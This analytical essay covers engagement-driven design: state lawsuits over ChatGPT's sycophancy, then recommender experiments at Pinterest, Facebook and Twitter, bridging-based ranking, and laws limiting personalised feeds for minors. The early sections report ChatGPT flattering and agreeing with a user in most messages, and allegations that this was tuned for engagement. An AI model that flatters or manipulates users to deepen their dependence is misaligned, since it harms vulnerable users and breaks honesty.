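The trial's results do not rule out harm to unusual users. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, barely above the minimum for the $100 payment, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, while the people in the newspaper reports talked for hours. Of the 2,539 people who signed up, 61% did not complete the study, and those who stayed may differ from those who left. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the slight fall in average loneliness over the four weeks could be due to the season. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* notes that both studies excluded people who said they were under 18. Both also covered only conversations in English.

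### The states go to court

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reported a demand for documents that focused on sycophancy. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that eight more states filed separate suits on 14 October, with much of the same wording. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it was not. They cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and dependence.

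Private plaintiffs have brought dozens of other cases. One, reported in NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*, alleges that OpenAI engineered GPT-4o to maximise engagement by using memory, displaying empathy and affirming people's emotions. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group, announced three more in October, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

The Florida Attorney General's complaint makes the strongest claim about motive. It alleges that sycophancy is a feature OpenAI designed to draw people into ever deeper conversations, which give the company more training data and help it sell more expensive subscriptions. Brooks, for example, upgraded to a paid plan after ChatGPT told him that his theory required it.

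The evidence that ChatGPT is sycophantic is stronger than the evidence that OpenAI deliberately designed it to be. The complaint cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT said "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This ratio is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people often ask chatbots whether they can help with something, and the answer is usually yes. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, found stronger evidence in Brooks's logs, where ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. These figures show how badly one conversation went, but not whether anyone at OpenAI intended it.

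What we know about the company's part in all this comes from sources of very different strength:

| Claim | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Users' ratings entered the reward, and the combined changes weakened the primary signal | OpenAI |
| Some testers had doubts, and OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B test liked it | OpenAI |
| Those users were also more likely to return daily | Four employees, to reporters |
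| An internal message said the safer model wasn't connecting with users and linked to a target for daily users | Four employees, to reporters |
| OpenAI designed sycophancy to keep people talking | Florida, in court |

The first four are compatible with a company that never wanted a sycophantic chatbot but measured success in a way that favoured one, which would be negligence at most. The states may not need to prove more, because a claim that OpenAI misled parents about safety can succeed without a finding on why the chatbot flattered people.

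According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. OpenAI may find it harder than Meta did to rely on Section 230, because ChatGPT itself wrote the replies in these cases.

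The A/B results for HH and the discussion before its launch would be the most useful documents for establishing OpenAI's motive. They would show how much extra daily use OpenAI expected from the update, and whether anyone weighed that against the testers' warning.

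## Attempts to replace engagement as the objective

If an engagement objective causes harm, replacing it while leaving the rest of the app alone should reduce that harm. Several companies have made such changes, mostly to keep their users rather than to test a theory. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) sets out what platform staff learned from these changes. It reports on the workshop that Milli and colleagues cited in favour of surveys, where platform staff and academics discussed 20 propositions about ranking. The paper gives the public evidence for each, much of it from leaked Facebook documents, but some propositions are supported only by the word of unnamed platforms.

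Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company can maximise something at four different levels:

| Level | What it decides | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal | What staff try to raise | Daily users, revenue |
| Comparison with a holdout group, over 6–12 months | Whether a team has met its goal | Change in views, daily users or quality |
| Launch test, over 1–2 weeks | Whether a change goes live | Change in clicks, views or quality |
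| Ranking score | Which posts come first | Predicted clicks, predicted quality |

Proposals to replace engagement usually concern the ranker's objective. But if a company still uses clicks to decide what to launch, it will tend to reject any new ranking score that reduces them. Facebook's fix for reshares ran into this problem at the level above the ranker.

### Losses that turn into gains

The most common addition to engagement is a quality score, which rates an item regardless of who sees it. For example, it might estimate whether a headline is clickbait. Many workshop participants had found that quality and predicted engagement conflict, especially for political and health posts.

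Facebook tested its quality scores by removing some of them for a randomly chosen group of users. The removal mainly affected clickbait and pages full of adverts. After a month, these users were more active than everyone else and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years they were less active, but a two-week launch test would have shown only the early increase and favoured scrapping the clickbait filter.

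After YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time also fell at first. It was down 0.5% after three weeks, and the gain Goodrow reports came later.

Meta has reported a similar reversal from an experiment in which it sent people fewer notifications. Use fell at first, but the fall later reversed. One plausible explanation is that people who get many pointless notifications learn to ignore them all. Notifications are part of the interface, so the experiment isn't evidence about ranking. It does suggest that a short launch test can make sending too many notifications look good for business when it is actually bad.

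In these cases the length of the test determined which product looked better, so at least some of the clickbait on these platforms would have come from an objective that measured only short-term results. This is encouraging, because the company could fix the problem out of self-interest. However, every outcome here is a measure of use. Companies also have more reason to publicise a change that eventually increased use than one that helped users but permanently reduced views.

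Outsiders can easily overestimate the conflict between quality and engagement because they see only the items a ranker selects. Suppose a ranker scores items from 0 to 10 on each and shows those whose scores add up to at least 12. An item with a quality of 3 appears only if its engagement score is at least 9, while an item with a quality of 9 needs only 3. Among the items shown, quality and engagement will look opposed even if they are unrelated in the full catalogue.

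### Turning a return visit into a reward

If long-term behaviour is more informative, a company could train its ranker on retention itself. But a return visit happens days later, and nobody can tell which of the 300 pictures someone scrolled past on Tuesday brought them back on Friday.

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest avoids this problem. Pinterest shows people images, called Pins, which they can save to collections. The company looked for behaviour on a single day that predicts more frequent use afterwards. It studied people who had been active on at most one day a week for two weeks, about 4% of whom became active on at least three days a week for the next two weeks.

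A model was trained on hundreds of thousands of these records to identify the 4% from what they did on the day in between. When it scored one person who became a regular and one who didn't, the regular got the higher score 65–70% of the time. Saving Pins and opening one related Pin after another predicted regular use. Skimming across many topics predicted that a person would not become a regular, once the model adjusted for how many Pins they had seen.

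Pinterest then turned the promising behaviour into a reward. When someone opens a Pin, the system adds up what they do in the rest of the session:

reward = Σ γ^(i−1) × value of the i-th action afterwards

Only actions such as saves, downloads and screenshots have a value, and the discount factor γ reduces the credit for later ones. Suppose γ is 0.9 and a save is worth 1. Someone opens a picture of a bookshelf, passes over the first related Pin, saves the second, passes over the third and saves the fourth. The bookshelf's total is 0.9 + 0.73, or about 1.63, even though nobody saved the bookshelf picture itself. The ranker learns to predict this total for every Pin and adds the prediction to the Pin's score.

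Pinterest added two other signals. One lowers the score of Pins that people tend to open and close almost immediately. The other gives extra weight in training to Pins that someone engaged with and that were unlike their existing interests, which works against the narrowing of a feed. These are the results on the home feed:

| Signal | Sessions with a meaningful action | Time spent |
|---|---|---|
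| Later downloads and screenshots | +0.36% | +0.10% |
| Penalty for quick closes | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| New interests | +0.10% | +0.15% |

The first signal also raised the number of weekly users by about 0.1%. The first version of the penalty defined a "quick close" as under one second for all users. The overall figures improved, which hid a decline in retention and engagement among lighter users. Pinterest halved the threshold for that group, and the trend turned positive.

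Most of the Pinterest trials lasted three to four weeks. At that point, Facebook users without the clickbait filter were still more active than other users, so trials this short can't distinguish a lasting gain from one that later reverses.

### A better proxy or only a slower one

Pinterest reasons that deeper actions lead to longer sessions and then to faster returns, which add up to retention. Wang and colleagues concede that the link between long sessions and fast returns is observational. People who love Pinterest stay longer and come back sooner, so keeping someone else on the app longer may not bring them back. Pinterest started from the idea that engagement is a poor guide to the long run, but it ended up rewarding engagement later in the session. It calls the chain of related Pins a "rabbit hole", apparently as a term of approval.

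A company that could optimise retention directly would still keep most of its engagement predictions. Several platforms represented at the workshop had left some users on roughly chronological feeds for long periods, and those users spent less time on the platforms and returned less often. At Twitter, users in such a group saw about 38% fewer posts a day.

The case for retention is that people eventually notice clickbait and leave. The trouble is that a habit they regret also brings them back, and waiting longer doesn't correct for that. Suppose someone opens an app with probability v on a day after not using it, and with probability v + h on a day after using it, where h is the pull of habit. In the long run they open it on a share of days equal to

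v / (1 − h)

| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of opening after a day without it (v) | 40% | 20% |
| Extra chance after a day of use (h) | 20% | 70% |
| Share of days opened in the long run | 50% | 67% |

App B has higher retention, even though people who have had a day away are half as likely to open it. A two-year trial would favour B just as a two-month trial would. Retention is therefore better than clicks for detecting faults that drive people away, such as misleading headlines, but it may be no better for detecting compulsive use.

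A company could separate the two by interrupting the habit, for instance by paying a random group of users to stay away for a while and observing what they do when the payments stop. In a study by Allcott and colleagues, Facebook users who had stayed away for four weeks used it much less when they returned, which suggests that habit had been part of their retention.

### Asking people, and predicting what they would have said

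Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already surveying users about individual posts and training models to predict the answers. The platform chooses at random whom to ask and about which post, so a determined minority can't flood the results as it can with likes.

The clearest field result is from a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020. When the company used predictions of whether users would call a post "worth your time" when ranking political content, views of misinformation fell by 12%. If nothing else differed between the groups, the old ranking score was causing some of the exposure to misinformation.

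The effect on retention is less certain than Milli and colleagues' citation of the workshop might suggest. Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but some of their other models did not, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence.

The predictions are also weak. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and real answers at around 0.2. If both follow bell curves, the model picks which of two posts a user would rate higher about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The stated-preference timeline on Twitter avoided this problem by using people's real answers.

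Survey answers also depend on the wording. People respond differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make other people angry. On a five-point scale, nearly everyone gives a 4 or a 5, which may be why YouTube once offered choices ranging from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

A company can exploit this sensitivity by testing questions until it finds an innocuous one that justifies demoting what it already wanted to demote. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. The cause may have been good, but answers to a question chosen for that reason are not independent evidence of what users want. Creators might also be able to raise a post's predicted satisfaction by buying likes, because the models predict survey answers partly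 from engagement.

### Approval from both sides of a divide

Another approach, called bridging-based ranking, promotes posts that get approval from people who usually disagree with each other. The simplest version scores a post by its approval rate in whichever group likes it less. The approval rates below are invented.

| Post | Left | Right | Average | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on a right-wing politician | 60% | 2% | 31% | 2% |
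| Accurate correction of a right-wing rumour | 50% | 8% | 29% | 8% |
| Flood warning | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The average puts the attack first and the flood warning last. The bridging score reverses the order.

Community Notes on X, originally called Birdwatch, uses a subtler version to choose which user-written notes appear under misleading posts. Nobody has to label the raters as left or right, because the system estimates their positions from how they rate. In outline, it models each rating as

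rating = baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

In a simple example without the first two terms, left-wing raters are at −1 and right-wing raters are at +1. If the left gives a note 1 and the right gives it 0, the best fit is a helpfulness of 0.5 and a position of −0.5. If both sides give another note 0.8, its helpfulness is 0.8 and its position is zero. The system selects notes with high helpfulness, so it favours the second note, even though neither side rates it as highly as the left rates the first.

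Twitter's researchers found that notes chosen this way rated higher for helpfulness and correcting false information. An internal Facebook study of comments in 2020 found that those with engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be more respectful and helpful. Neither study tested a whole feed ranked by bridging, and notes are a favourable case because people write them to inform.

As the correction in the table shows, an accurate post does badly if one side won't accept it. The method also accounts only for the main divide, so a joke about a small religious minority could do well by pleasing both left and right. A cheater could use several accounts to build up a record of voting with the other side, then use them to approve their own side's notes.

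A bridging score can also fail more crudely, by counting engagement as approval. The quarrel about wood stoves would draw comments from both sides, so it would get a high score for bringing people together.

### Controls that few people touch

Mute buttons, topic settings and "see less" options let users correct a feed themselves. On most platforms, no more than a few per cent of people use any control other than following accounts. One platform raised participation as much as tenfold by methods such as putting a control on every item.

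Defaults strongly influence what users choose. According to an internal Meta document that Massachusetts quoted in a lawsuit, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in. When Meta hid them by default, 35% left them hidden. The low opt-in rate is therefore weak evidence that people don't mind seeing like counts.

Even if users rarely give feedback, a platform can train a model on it to improve the ranking for everyone. In 2022, Facebook used taps on the X in the corner of posts to train a model that predicts dislike, and added its predictions to the ranking without changing the interface. This raised the rating of posts as "worth your time" by 3.3% and reduced the prevalence of viral inflammatory content by 8–10%.

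Users can abuse reports and dismissals to bury opponents' posts. Platforms respond by limiting how much one account's complaints count, or by giving accounts trust scores based on their record.

### Looking for an effect on well-being

Most of these trials measured what people saw or did. Facebook's change to meaningful social interactions was the largest replacement of an objective in which the company also asked people directly about their well-being. In 2018 it surveyed 100,000 people and compared those who had the new ranking with a group kept off it for six months. It found no difference in general well-being.

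This counts against the ranking objective having a large effect on the average user's happiness. But the experiment compared only two engagement objectives and, like the later election experiment, left out how publishers adapt.

A serious effect on a few people may also barely change the average. Broad measures such as well-being and polarisation usually move by less than 0.05 standard deviations in ranking experiments. A trial needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.05. If a new ranker lowered well-being by half a standard deviation, a large harm, for 2% of users, the average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations, and detecting that would take about 157,000 people in each group. Facebook's survey would probably have missed it. Narrower questions are easier to answer. One platform told the workshop that it is possible to reduce the unwanted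 contact teenagers receive from strangers but quite difficult to raise general well-being.

### Laws aimed at the feed

Legislators have begun to restrict the objective directly, though only for minors.

| Law | Covers | Main rule for feeds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 976 | Under 18 | No feed personalised from past behaviour without a parent's verified consent; one hour a day by default | Judge refused to block it; appeal pending in November 2026 |
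| California, AB 1709 | Under 16 | No personalised feeds or autoplay | Due on 1 January 2027; under challenge in court |
| New York, SAFE for Kids Act | Under 18 | No feed based on past likes or engagement without a parent's consent | Due on 25 January 2027 |
| EU KIDS Act | Under 18 | Stated preferences get the most weight; implicit signals off by default | Proposed in September 2026 |

SB 976 also requires a tool that lets parents make a non-personalised feed the default, according to Rijo (2026) in *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss*. Earlier litigation by the trade group NetChoice blocked the law's limits on notifications and its rule that platforms hide like counts from minors by default. Age checks start in January 2027.

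AB 1709 is stricter. *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on it in September, and *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect* (Alajaji, 2026) gives its start date.

New York enacted its law in 2024 and finished the rules in July 2026. The rules also bar apps from sending minors notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. (Vielkind, 2026, *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*). Kalau (2026) gives the compliance date in *New York's SAFE for Kids rules will restrict addictive algorithmic feeds*. Adults will have to prove their age to keep their usual feeds, so the law burdens people it isn't meant to protect.

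The EU proposal is the only one of the four that prescribes a replacement for engagement. Its Article 10 would require recommenders to give "primary weight" to what minors explicitly say they want, and to switch off by default any recommendation driven by implicit signals, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*. Platforms would also have to evaluate their recommenders on safety and mental health, and avoid content that becomes risky through repetition, which matters when a teenager sincerely asks for videos about loneliness.

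Another article forbids designs likely to encourage compulsive use, such as endless feeds without meaningful breaks. These protections would apply unless the provider had established that a user was over 18 (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU’s Digital Rulebook?*). The Commission has demanded similar changes from TikTok under existing law. The European Parliament and the member states must still agree to the proposal. Parliament has already called for a ban on engagement-based recommendation for minors (European Parliament, *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*).

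The American laws target personalisation rather than engagement. A feed that shows every teenager the most-viewed videos worldwide uses nothing about the individual's past behaviour, so it would seem to comply with SB 976. It would still reward whatever holds attention, though it would maximise engagement less accurately. Chronological feeds have other problems, such as the higher share of untrustworthy content that users saw in the Facebook election experiment.

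Researchers could also use the laws to study the objective's effects, by comparing people just under 18 with people just over it before and after the rules start. SB 976 introduces a time limit along with the feed rule, so the effects of the two would be hard to separate. But TikTok already has a 60-minute default limit for under-18s, so a change in how Californian teenagers fare on TikTok would be easier to attribute to the feed rule. Some uncertainty would remain, because teenagers can dismiss TikTok's limit more easily than SB 976's, which only a parent can lift.

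### Whether a feed is speech

TikTok, Meta and Google argue that SB 976 violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In its complaint, TikTok describes the For You feed as its own editorial speech, like a newspaper's choice of stories. In 2024, the Supreme Court held in Moody v. NetChoice that a platform's decisions about what to allow are protected expression.

Judge Edward Davila found on 5 August 2026 that the companies were unlikely to win. He wrote that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). In his view, barring self-harm content expresses a value judgement, but showing someone cat videos because a model predicts that they will watch does not.

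He refused a second time later that month, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*. MediaPost's *Platforms Petition Court To Block Kids Recommendation Restrictions* (2026) reports that Meta had warned that without prompt relief it would have to "fundamentally transform its services". The case is now before the Ninth Circuit. Calvert (2026) argues in *Banning Personalized Social Media Content Feeds for Minors Is Unproductive and Misguided* that the federal courts should block AB 1709 too.

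The mirror comparison fits a ranker that only predicts engagement, but real rankers do more. Cunningham and colleagues report that a full ranking algorithm often has hundreds of extra terms, and that most platforms give substantial weight to quality. Those terms look much more like editorial judgement. Under the ruling, the claim to protection is therefore weakest for a ranker that only predicts viewing time, and stronger for one that its owner has adjusted for accuracy, civility or approval across political divides. Companies that make the changes reformers recommend may therefore find it easier to challenge the laws reformers want.
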